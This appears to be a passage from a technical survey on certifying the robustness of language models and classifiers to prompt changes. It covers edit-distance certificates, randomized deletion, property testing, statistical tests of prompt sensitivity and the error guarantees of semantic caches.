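An average over real data gives no weight to hidden states that no text produces, which Sun and colleagues call "dead space", but it can hide rare failures. Volatility also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If training makes them all ten times as long and the next layer compensates, volatility falls to a tenth while the model behaves as before.

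The paper's main theorem is meant to turn the average into a probabilistic certificate. It covers every input whose hidden state lies within δ of a reference set of inputs. According to the paper, the probability that such an input differs in loss from the rest of the data by more than η, on average, is at most εδ/η, divided by a factor that depends on the size of the set and the spread of the layer.

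As printed, the inequality seems to need a further condition. Suppose 1% of inputs form a tight cluster with a loss of 1, and the rest are about 1 away from it and have a loss of 0. The volatility averaged over all pairs is then about 0.02. For δ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, with the cluster as the reference set, the theorem gives a chance of about 0.4%. The true chance is 100%, because every input within 0.1 of the cluster belongs to it, and its loss differs by 1 from that of nearly all other inputs. Averaging only over pairs with different outputs raises the theorem's figure to about 20%, which is still too low.

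A weaker bound holds if volatility is averaged over all pairs. When no two hidden states are more than B apart, the average difference in loss is at most εB. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction εB/η of inputs can have a loss that differs from that of the other inputs by more than η on average. In the example this limit is about 4%, and the true fraction is 1%. The bound applies to the population of inputs as a whole, so it doesn't limit how much the loss can change near a particular prompt.

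The practical results do not depend on the theorem. Sun and colleagues used TextFooler, a program that replaces words with synonyms until the prediction changes, to attack several models trained to classify film reviews. Average volatility explained 35% of the variation between models in how often the attack succeeded. When they then added volatility to the training loss, accuracy under attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT, from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 and from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5. Accuracy on the original reviews also rose slightly.

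On ANLI, a set of entailment problems that people wrote to mislead models, the changes were mostly much smaller, and T5 lost 1.7 points in the hardest round. The training therefore helped most against word substitutions in a task with two possible labels. Sun and colleagues count the attacker's edits as harmless because they should not change the review's sentiment. For a model that writes its own replies, someone would first have to define a loss for every prompt.

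## Bounds in edit distance: a metric that can be certified

The bounds on whole language models don't connect hidden states to sentence embeddings. Measuring distance on the texts themselves avoids this problem, because the number of edits needed to turn one prompt into another doesn't depend on any encoder. For some classifiers, edit distance also allows a proof that covers every text within a given number of edits.

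### Counting edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning "tablet" into "stable" takes two edits, inserting an "s" at the front and deleting the final "t". A program finds the distance by filling in a table of the distances between each beginning of one text and each beginning of the other. Each entry is computed from three neighbouring entries, so two texts of 100 characters take about 10,000 steps. The distance obeys the triangle inequality. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) recommends this distance for language models.

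The simpler Hamming distance counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It is 6 for "tablet" and "stable", which differ at every position. Both distances can also count words or tokens instead of characters. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) proves that the Levenshtein distance between sequences of equal length never exceeds the Hamming distance. A certificate for two Levenshtein edits therefore also covers any two substitutions, but a certificate for two substitutions doesn't cover changing "tablet" to "stable", which takes two Levenshtein edits but six substitutions.

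Edit distance changes which values of L are informative in graded invariance. Two different texts are always at least one edit apart, and total variation never exceeds 1, so every model satisfies the bound with L = 1. To limit the output change after r edits, L has to be below 1/r.

### How far one edit moves an older embedding

Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, proved bounds of this kind for three established methods for turning text into a vector. They measured the input change in Hamming distance over tokens and the output change in Euclidean distance.

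The first method concatenates the vectors of all tokens. If no two token vectors are more than M apart, replacing s tokens changes s separate blocks of the result and moves it by at most M·√s, by Pythagoras' theorem. The method is therefore Hölder continuous with exponent ½. Because s is a whole number, √s never exceeds s, so this bound is stronger than a Lipschitz bound with the same constant.

The second method, TF-IDF, has one coordinate per dictionary word. The coordinate is the word's share of the text times a weight that is higher for words found in fewer documents. For a text of T words, Catellier and colleagues bound the movement by

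4 · m · v · s/T,

where v is the largest weight and m is the number of times the text's most frequent word occurs. They note that m can be as large as T, in which case the bound no longer falls with length. A direct argument avoids this. Replacing one word lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so the vector moves by at most √2·v/T, and s replacements move it by at most √2·v·s/T.

TF-IDF vectors are usually rescaled to length 1, and for these Catellier and colleagues obtained a bound proportional to √(s/T), provided that s is small enough. When they replaced five random words in longer and longer excerpts from film reviews, the largest change they found in the vector shrank roughly as predicted. They also proved a Lipschitz bound for doc2vec, which fits a vector to each document so that it helps predict the document's missing words. That proof was harder because doc2vec has to solve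 a new optimisation problem for each new document.

Long texts therefore need a larger L than short ones. If the T words in a text are all different and have equal weight, replacing s of them moves the rescaled TF-IDF vector by exactly √(2s/T). One replacement moves a 50-word text by 0.20 and a 500-word text by 0.063. If that one word reverses an instruction and the output must change by 0.9, L has to be at least 4.5 for the short text and 14 for the long one. Catellier and colleagues acknowledge that changing a word can flip a text's meaning and that a vectorizer sensitive to meaning should reflect this, but their bounds show that such a change can move the TF-IDF vector of a long text only slightly.

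### How LipsLev certifies a classifier

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) bounds how much character edits can change the class scores, so the bound covers the classifier as well as the embedding. Its method, LipsLev, applies to convolutional text classifiers. The attacks it considers are tiny edits. In its examples, a news item about Spain begins with "E2lections", and "today's" becomes "todaK's" in a report on a basketball match.

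A simplified classifier shows why convolution suits this distance. The classifier scores every window of five neighbouring characters between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. Blanks at both ends of the text ensure that every character falls in five windows. Substituting a character affects only those five windows, so the sum changes by at most 5. Inserting a character replaces the four windows that spanned the gap with five new ones, which also changes the sum by at most 5. A deletion reverses this step, so the same bound applies. All the other windows keep their scores, even if they move, because the classifier applies the same scoring rule at every position. A network with separate weights for each position would lack this bound, since one insertion shifts every later character to different weights.

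Checking single edits is enough because a text r edits away can be reached one edit at a time, so the sum changes by at most 5r. Dividing the sum by 5 gives a detector that is 1-Lipschitz in Levenshtein distance, meaning its output changes by at most 1 per edit.

Networks with several layers need a distance between sequences of vectors, because each layer passes such a sequence to the next. LipsLev uses the edit distance with real penalty (ERP). Deleting or inserting a vector adds its length to the distance, and substituting one vector for another adds the length of their difference. If each character is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the length of a vector is its largest absolute coordinate, every edit adds 1 and the ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains that the method divides each layer's output by that layer's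 Lipschitz constant. The constants of successive layers multiply, so the whole network then has a constant of at most 1. LipsLev does this division during training, so the network can learn to separate the classes under the constraint.

The certificate comes from the margin, which is the winning class's lead over the runner-up, as it does for classifiers on sentence embeddings. If each edit changes the margin by at most 1, a margin of 2.4 guarantees the same prediction after any two edits. The margin can be computed from the network's output on the original text, without searching over edited texts.

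### Accuracy and running time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues report verified accuracy, the share of texts for which the network's prediction is both correct and guaranteed. On AG-News, a collection of news items on world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology, verified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two.

These figures are low. The four topics in AG-News are equally common, so a classifier that labels everything "sports" is right on 25% of the items. No edit can change its answer, so its verified accuracy is 25% at every distance, which is higher than LipsLev's at two edits.

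A low score doesn't prove that the remaining predictions are fragile, and the same is true of Casadio and colleagues' verifiability scores. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) also note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks of this kind, that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

LipsLev's clearest advantage is speed. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that it is four orders of magnitude faster than earlier approaches, so a check that took three hours would take about one second. Searching is slow because there are so many possible edits. With an alphabet of 70 characters, a 100-character text has about 14,000 variants at one edit and nearly 100 million at two. LipsLev covers all of them by running the network once.

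### Extending the certificate to transformers

LipsLev works only for convolutional networks, and ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, avoid both problems by treating the transformer as a black box. They make many shortened copies of the text by deleting words at random, classify each copy with the model, and return the most common class. They describe LipsLev as having significantly lower accuracy and smaller guarantees than this approach.

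A short argument explains why deletion gives a bound. Suppose two texts differ in one word and the procedure deletes each word with probability 0.9. If it makes the same deletions in both texts, the differing word disappears nine times out of ten, and the shortened copies are then identical. The vote shares for the two texts can therefore differ by at most 0.1 in total variation. The same holds for an inserted or deleted word. With deletion probability ψ, this gives

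D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ (1 − ψ) · d(x, y),

where M(x) is the distribution of votes and d is the Levenshtein distance in words. This is graded invariance with L = 1 − ψ for all pairs of texts, whatever model casts the votes. For r edits, the slightly tighter limit is 1 − ψʳ. With ψ = 0.9, a class with 95% of the votes keeps at least 54% after any five word edits, so it still wins.

The guarantee depends on showing the model only one word in ten, which may be enough to recognise spam but not to follow an instruction. It covers the voting procedure, not the transformer on its own. Running the procedure takes thousands of classifications per text: Huang and colleagues used 4,000 shortened copies per certificate. Because the vote shares are estimates, each certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

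AdaptDel adjusts the deletion rate ψ to the length of the text, since long texts can lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. The proof is more complicated because texts of different lengths have different deletion rates. Huang and colleagues tested AdaptDel with the transformer RoBERTa on restaurant and film reviews, spam and unreliable news. Its accuracy without a guarantee was at most two points lower than that of earlier methods based on random deletion or masking, and its average certified number of edits was more than 50% higher.

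They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 230-word text in which any of 50,000 words can go in each position, this corresponds to only about five more edited words, because each additional edit multiplies the number of reachable texts by several million.

### A negation and a restatement

Edit distance makes the bound provable, but it tracks meaning even less well than sentence embeddings do. The table compares four texts with the instruction "withhold the study drug", ignoring capitalization.

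| Text | Relation to the original | Edits in characters | Edits in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| withold the study drug | Typing error | 1 | 1 |
| do not withhold the study drug | Negation | 7 | 2 |
| administer the study drug | Opposite order | 9 | 1 |
| do not give trial medication | Restatement | 24 | 5 |

Both reversals are much closer to the original than the restatement is, because edit distance counts exactly the changes in wording that Frias describes. L must be at least 0.13 per character to allow the negation to change the output by 0.9, but at most 0.004 to limit the restatement's change to 0.1. With L = 0.13, the bound for the restatement is about 3.1, which is vacuous.

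Counting edits by word doesn't help, because replacing "withhold" with "administer" then takes no more edits than the typing error. Training can't help either, because the number of edits between two texts is fixed. An encoder, by contrast, can learn to move a negated sentence away from the original, as HedgeMPNet did.

Changing a single character can turn "10 mg" into "100 mg" or reverse a sentence's meaning. "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is now allergic to penicillin" differ by one substitution. A classifier that decides whether the patient may have penicillin should give the two sentences different labels. If it does, neither sentence can have a certificate for even one edit, because the other is one edit away. More generally, if a classifier correctly gives different answers to two texts that are t edits apart, neither text can have a certified radius of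 t or more.

Edit distance therefore suits tasks in which a few edits should rarely change the right answer. A news item about an election is still about world affairs if someone mistypes a letter or inserts a "not", and many spam messages are still spam after similar edits. Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning, and this surrogate is often good enough for topic and spam filters.

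Edit-distance bounds work best for typing errors, which change only one or two characters even though they moved hidden states a long way in Liu and Chu's tests. Deliberate tampering is harder to cover because a spammer who can change two characters can usually change twenty. A certificate for one or two edits protects against such a spammer only if something else, such as a spelling check or a limit on message length, restricts how much of the text they can alter.

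## Statistical checks on sampled prompts and cached answers

Verifiers can handle only small classifiers, and edit distance ignores meaning, so checking graded invariance on a full-size language model requires running it on pairs of prompts and comparing the outputs. These tests cannot prove that the bound always holds, but they can put an upper limit on how often it fails for prompts like those sampled.

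### What one pair can show

A single pair with D(M(x), M(y)) > L·d(x, y) refutes graded invariance. The largest ratio D/d in a sample is a lower bound on the true L if the tester knows D exactly.

When the tester estimates D from sampled replies, the largest ratio can be far too high. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.80 on every prompt, so the true D is always 0, and a tester compares 3,000 pairs at a distance of 0.05. With 100 replies per prompt, each measured gap has a standard error of nearly 0.06. The largest of the 3,000 gaps will be around 0.2 by chance, so the tester would report a ratio of about 4. The tester can correct this by drawing fresh replies for the pair with the largest ratio. With 2,000 new replies to each prompt, the standard error falls to about 0.013, and the selection doesn't bias the new estimate because these replies weren't used to choose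 the pair.

### Why no sample gives an upper limit on L

Take a question with two possible answers, and let p(x) be the probability of "yes" on prompt x. Total variation between two outputs is then |p(x) − p(y)|. Suppose p obeys the bound on every pair from a finite sample S. Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions*, include a proof of the well-known fact that such a function extends to the whole space. With a general constant L, the extension is

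g(x) = max over v in S of [p(v) − L·d(x, v)],

with 0 in place of any negative value.

To see that g obeys the bound, take two prompts x and z, and let w be the sampled prompt that gives the maximum for x. By definition, g(z) is at least p(w) − L·d(z, w). So g(x) − g(z) is at most L·[d(z, w) − d(x, w)], which is at most L·d(x, z) by the triangle inequality. Replacing negative values with 0 never moves two values further apart. On the sampled prompts, g equals p because p obeys the bound there. The argument relies on the triangle inequality, so it works for straight-line distance but not for 1 − cosine.

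For example, let L be 1.5, and suppose two sampled prompts 0.2 apart have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. A third prompt, outside the sample, is 0.15 from each of them. Any probability between 0.575 and 0.825 on the third prompt satisfies the bound. A model that gives it 0.1 violates the bound, but if it gives the same probabilities on the two sampled prompts, the sampled outputs alone can't distinguish it from a model that satisfies the bound. An upper limit on L has to come from something else, such as the network's weights.

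### Zero violations in 3,000 pairs

A sample can still show that violations are rare. If a share q of all pairs violates the bound, n independent pairs contain no violation with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper limit on q at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test finds no violations, the limit on the violation rate is about 1% for 300 pairs and 0.1% for 3,000. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 violations in a million pairs. One violation among 3,000 pairs refutes the bound and raises the limit to about 0.16%.

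The pairs have to be independent, so 3,000 pairs require 6,000 separately drawn prompts. A hundred prompts form 4,950 pairs, but a single odd prompt appears in 99 of them. Using each prompt only once leaves 50 pairs, and finding no violations among them only limits the violation rate to 5.8%. When violations occur, counting pairs can exaggerate the problem. Lange and colleagues use a better measure, the smallest number of inputs whose outputs would have to change to remove all violations. If the odd prompt violates the bound with all 99 others and there are no other violations, that number is 1.

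The limit applies only to the distribution the tester drew the pairs from. Under the encoder all-mpnet-base, two random sentences are typically 1.40 apart, and a bound with L = 1.5 allows any change in output once two prompts are more than 0.67 apart. A sample of 3,000 random pairs would therefore contain almost no violations, whatever the model did. The tester has to draw pairs that are close together, for example by rewording real prompts, and the result then depends on how the rewordings were made. Searching for violations is a better way to refute the bound, but a search that finds none gives no estimate of how common they are.

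### Allowing a small share of violations

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, build a tolerance for rare violations into the requirement. They continue the fairness research of Dwork and colleagues and also take the metric as given. Let h(x) be the probability that a classifier makes a positive decision about person x. The classifier is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if

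Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α

for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population. Here γ is a slack, like η in the practical form of graded invariance, and α is the share of pairs that may violate the bound.

The calculation with 3,000 pairs assumes that the model was fixed before the tester drew the sample. A training algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the data, so it could produce one that is fair on those data but not in the population. Rothblum and Yona prove that for many kinds of classifier, including linear and logistic ones, a large enough sample ensures with high probability that every classifier of that kind meeting the requirement on the sample also meets it in the population, with slightly larger α and γ. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of each increase, so halving both takes 16 times as much data. Their method uses each person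 in only one pair to keep the observations independent.

Requiring zero violations can make learning much harder. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Rothblum and Yona construct a task for which a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair can find one much better than guessing. An efficient algorithm does succeed when some violations are allowed.

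Allowing a share α of random pairs to violate the bound leaves small groups unprotected. A group that makes up 0.05% of the population takes part in about 0.1% of random pairs, so α = 0.1% allows all of those pairs to violate the bound. For language models, such a group could be the speakers of a rare dialect. The share α also has to be small compared with the share of random prompt pairs that are close enough for the bound to exclude anything. If that share is only one in 10,000, every model meets the requirement with α = 0.01%.

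### What property testing proves on a grid

Property testing studies how much a limited number of queries can establish about a function. In *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012) study functions on a hypergrid, the set of points with m whole-number coordinates, each from 1 to w. The distance between two points is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. A function is ε-far from the Lipschitz property if making it Lipschitz requires changing its value at more than a fraction ε of the points.

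The tester makes on the order of (m/ε)·log w queries, so the number of queries grows linearly with the number of coordinates. It always accepts a Lipschitz function and rejects an ε-far function with probability above two thirds, which repeated runs can raise. If a function violates the bound but is not ε-far, the tester may accept or reject it.

The tester compares random pairs of points that differ in a single coordinate. When each coordinate has only two values, these pairs are immediate neighbours. Checking neighbours is enough because single steps connect any two points, and the number of steps on the shortest path equals their distance. LipsLev needs to check only single edits for the same reason. The harder part of the proof is showing that an ε-far function has violations on the order of a fraction ε/m of all neighbouring pairs.

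Some prompts do form such a grid. For example, a template with 20 slots, each holding one of two synonyms, has 1,048,576 possible wordings. The distance between two wordings is the number of slots in which they differ. *Property Testing on Product Distributions* (Chakrabarty, Dixit and colleagues, 2014) gives an explicit query count of 50·m/ε when all wordings are equally likely, where m is the number of slots. For ε = 5%, that is 20,000 queries, or about 2% of the wordings. However, a function can pass the test while being Lipschitz on only 95% of the wordings, so outputs could be wrong on about 52,000 of them. The theorem also assumes that each query returns the function's exact value, not an estimate from sampled replies.

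Sentence embeddings lack the structure that makes this work. A tester cannot change one coordinate of an embedding and run the model on the result, because there may be no text with that embedding. Distances along a chain of texts also don't add up to the direct distance. If two prompts are 0.3 apart but the shortest chain of close neighbours between them is 0.9 long, checking each pair of neighbours only limits the output change to 0.9·L, three times the 0.3·L that graded invariance allows.

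Another obstacle is that the words in a prompt depend heavily on one another, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues cover product distributions, in which each coordinate varies independently. For arbitrary distributions, Lange and colleagues prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of coordinates in the worst case.

Their hard cases are hidden pairs of points, where the function is 0 at one point and r at the other. In one version the points are r steps apart, which the bound just permits, and in the other they are r − 1 steps apart, which violates it. The function satisfies the bound near each point, so a tester who finds one learns almost nothing about where the other is. Testers of language models have a similar difficulty, since they cannot tell from a prompt which rewording will change the answer.

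A standard tester may also reject a function because of a few isolated violations, which a language model probably has. Lange and colleagues give a tolerant tester for grids with two values per coordinate. It distinguishes functions within ε of being Lipschitz from those more than 2.01ε away, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with roughly the square root of the number of coordinates.

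### Testing whether replies differ by more than chance

For long replies, even estimating D for one pair is difficult, because two sampled replies almost never match word for word. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether a change to the prompt has any effect on the replies. Their null hypothesis is that the model has the same distribution of replies on both prompts. The test has four steps:

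1. Draw k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the changed prompt.
2. Embed all the replies. Compute the cosine similarity for every pair of replies to the original prompt, and for every pair that has one reply from each prompt.
3. Compare the two collections of cosines with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The result is the effect size, ω.
4. Shuffle the 2k replies into two random groups, compute ω again, and repeat this B times. The p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), where c is the number of shuffles that give an ω at least as large as the original one.

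If the null hypothesis is true, the original grouping is no different from a random one, so a very large ω would be unusual. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Shuffling needs no further replies from the model.

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected four medical roles to leave the replies unchanged and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, conference reviewer and child) to change them. The table shows the number of roles with a p-value below 0.05.

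| Model | Medical roles with a detected change (of 4) | Other roles with a detected change (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM 135M | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 |

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust than larger ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, which they count among the smaller models, fits their expectation as well as GPT-3.5 does. Three or four of the 72 tests would also give p-values below 0.05 by chance if no role had any effect. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the significance level by the number of tests, and few of these results would remain significant after that correction.

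The test can miss a change because of how it compares replies. Suppose a model answers the original prompt with "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and always answers the changed prompt with "yes". The total variation distance is 0.5. But two replies to the original prompt match half the time, and so do one reply to each prompt, so the two collections of cosines look alike and the test misses the change. Swapping the prompts reveals it, because two replies to the new baseline always match, while replies to different prompts still match only half the time. A tester should therefore run the test in both directions.

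Rauba and colleagues state that failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the test found no shift in the chosen similarity measure. The measure depends on a sentence encoder, and they assume that the encoder's distances follow human judgments of similarity. If replies change from "withhold the drug" to "administer the drug" and the encoder places the two close together, the measured shift may be small.

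Rejecting the null hypothesis does not refute graded invariance either, because with enough replies the test can detect a tiny difference that L·d allows. A tester cannot use the effect size in place of D, because chance alone makes it positive, and GPT-4 had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25 for the medical roles. For replies with a few possible labels, a tester can instead compute a confidence interval for D and check whether all of it lies above L·d.

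The test can also show whether a model responds to changes that matter. In a second experiment, Rauba and colleagues edited patient details in questions about heart disease, including some that should have affected the recommendation, such as cholesterol level, and some that should not have, such as the patient's name. Phi-3 detected more of the relevant changes than any other model when the allowed false-alarm rate was 1%, and Mistral 7B detected the most at 5%.

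### Semantic caches and vCache

When a new prompt arrives, a semantic cache finds the stored prompt with the closest embedding, then either returns its answer (a hit) or runs the language model. Two prompts that share a stored answer have an output distance of 0, so a hit satisfies graded invariance automatically, but the answer is wrong if the two prompts needed different ones. *A Measure-Theoretic Account of Semantic Caching* (Avdimetaj, 2026) cites a practitioner's report that 3 to 7% of hits are wrong at cosine thresholds of 0.93 to 0.95. At those rates, a support service with 10,000 queries a day and a 30% hit rate would return 90 to 210 wrong answers daily.

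Most caches use one fixed threshold, as did the checks that Frias audited. The system vCache instead learns a rule for each stored prompt, and its operator sets a limit b on the share of queries that may receive a wrong answer. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) describes and tests vCache. Whenever vCache runs the model, it checks whether the stored answer would have been correct. It uses these results to fit an S-shaped curve for each stored prompt, which estimates how likely the answer is to be correct at a given cosine similarity.

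Let a be a cautious estimate of that probability, taken from the low end of what the labels allow. The cache then reuses the answer with probability

b/(1 − a), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

The chance of returning a wrong answer is at most (1 − a) · b/(1 − a) = b. With b set to 1%, vCache reuses an answer 20% of the time when a is 0.95, half the time when a is 0.98, and always when a is at least 0.99. Two stored prompts can have very different curves, so at the same cosine vCache may reuse the answer for one and call the model for the other.

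According to Avdimetaj, the vCache paper reports hit rates up to 12.5 times higher and error rates up to 26 times lower than those of caches with static thresholds and fine-tuned encoders. Cui and colleagues reimplemented vCache from its official code and compared it with their own cache, Surplus, on five streams of chat prompts, classification tasks and web searches, with error limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

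| Rule for reusing an answer | Combinations within the limit (of 15) | Worst error, as a multiple of the limit | Hit rate on web searches at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of at least 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 | 23.2% |
| Cosine of at least 0.99 | 10 | 5.2 | 8.6% |
| One threshold, calibrated on the first 10% of queries | 12 | 18.0 | 5.4% |
| vCache | 14 | 1.43 | 3.5% |
| Surplus | 15 | 0.84 | 6.9% |

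On the three streams in random order, vCache's actual error rate was only 12 to 55% of the limit. Cui and colleagues give two reasons. First, vCache serves no hits from a stored prompt until that prompt has at least four labels, and at a limit of 1%, between 33 and 64% of its decisions involved a prompt with fewer. Second, it applies the limit to each query separately, so it cannot use the margin left by very safe queries to serve others. Surplus shares labels among prompts with the same answer and applies the error limit to the stream as a whole. It served 40% more hits than vCache on these three streams.

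The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all queries, not of hits. On the web searches, a cache with a 3.5% hit rate that reached the 1% limit would give wrong answers on 29% of its hits. Operators who want most reused answers to be right need to set the limit well below the expected hit rate.

### Different questions at maximal similarity

Raising the threshold cannot remove every error if some prompts with different meanings have a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum. Avdimetaj calls the remaining error rate a collision floor. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 queries have a cosine of 1 with a stored prompt, and that 6 of the 300 need a different answer from the stored one. Every threshold up to 1 accepts all 300, so at least 6 in 10,000 queries get a wrong answer. The cache can reduce that rate only by refusing some or all of the hits at a cosine of 1.

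Sentences with a small embedding distance can differ in meaning, most clearly when they use the same words in a different order. The PAWS dataset contains 108,463 pairs of sentences with high word overlap, including pairs in which swapping words changes the meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". TF-IDF ignores word order and gives these two phrases identical vectors, so no distance threshold can separate them.

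Avdimetaj reports that models trained on ordinary paraphrases had an accuracy below 40% on PAWS before targeted training. Word swaps are therefore hard to recognise, but their embeddings need not be identical. An encoder that takes word order into account will usually give a swapped pair a cosine slightly below 1. A strict enough threshold can exclude the pair, but it also reduces the number of correct hits. In tests by Cui and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 cut the hit rate on web searches from 23.2% to 8.6%.

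A randomized rule like vCache's can bring the error rate below the floor. If 2% of hits at a cosine of 1 are wrong and the limit is 1%, vCache can reuse the stored answer half the time and run the model otherwise. It then answers 1% of these queries wrongly but gives up half of the correct hits. This works only if the fitted curve reflects the errors at the highest similarities, but vCache's curve always rises with similarity.

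### What the guarantee assumes about future traffic

vCache's guarantee requires that queries are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that an S-shaped curve describes how correctness depends on similarity. It does not cover a service whose users move on to new topics, or an attacker who writes prompts to trigger false hits. Nor does it cover a question such as "Who won last night?", whose answer changes while its embedding stays the same.

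A calibrated threshold can fail badly when traffic changes. The one in the table came from conformal risk control, which guarantees an average error rate if the order of the queries carries no information. On a stream sorted by topic, the first 10% of queries did not resemble the rest, and the error rate reached 11.4% to 12.5% against a limit of 1%. vCache stayed within the limit on that stream even though its guarantee did not apply, probably because it kept collecting labels.

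The guarantee also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a reimplementation of vCache treated a stored answer as correct if it matched the model's own new answer. Between 62 and 92% of its hits were wrong when compared with the true answers, because the model was right only 8 to 38% of the time. The guarantee still held, since it covered agreement with the model. Cui and colleagues found that both vCache and Surplus served only 44 to 62% as many hits when a stricter language model judged which answers were interchangeable.

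Surplus includes a check that does not depend on the order or distribution of the queries. For a random share φ of the queries that it would have answered from storage, it runs the model instead and records whether the stored answer would have been wrong. If A of these audits find an error, the estimated number of wrong answers already served is

A · (1 − φ)/φ.

Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any stream, as long as the cache chooses its audits at random and independently of the past. With φ = 5%, three errors in the audits give an estimate of 57 wrong answers served. The estimate is imprecise when errors are rare, and the true number in this example could plausibly be from about 12 to 170. Surplus tightens its rule when the estimate exceeds the budget, so after a sudden change in traffic some users will get wrong answers before the rule is tightened.
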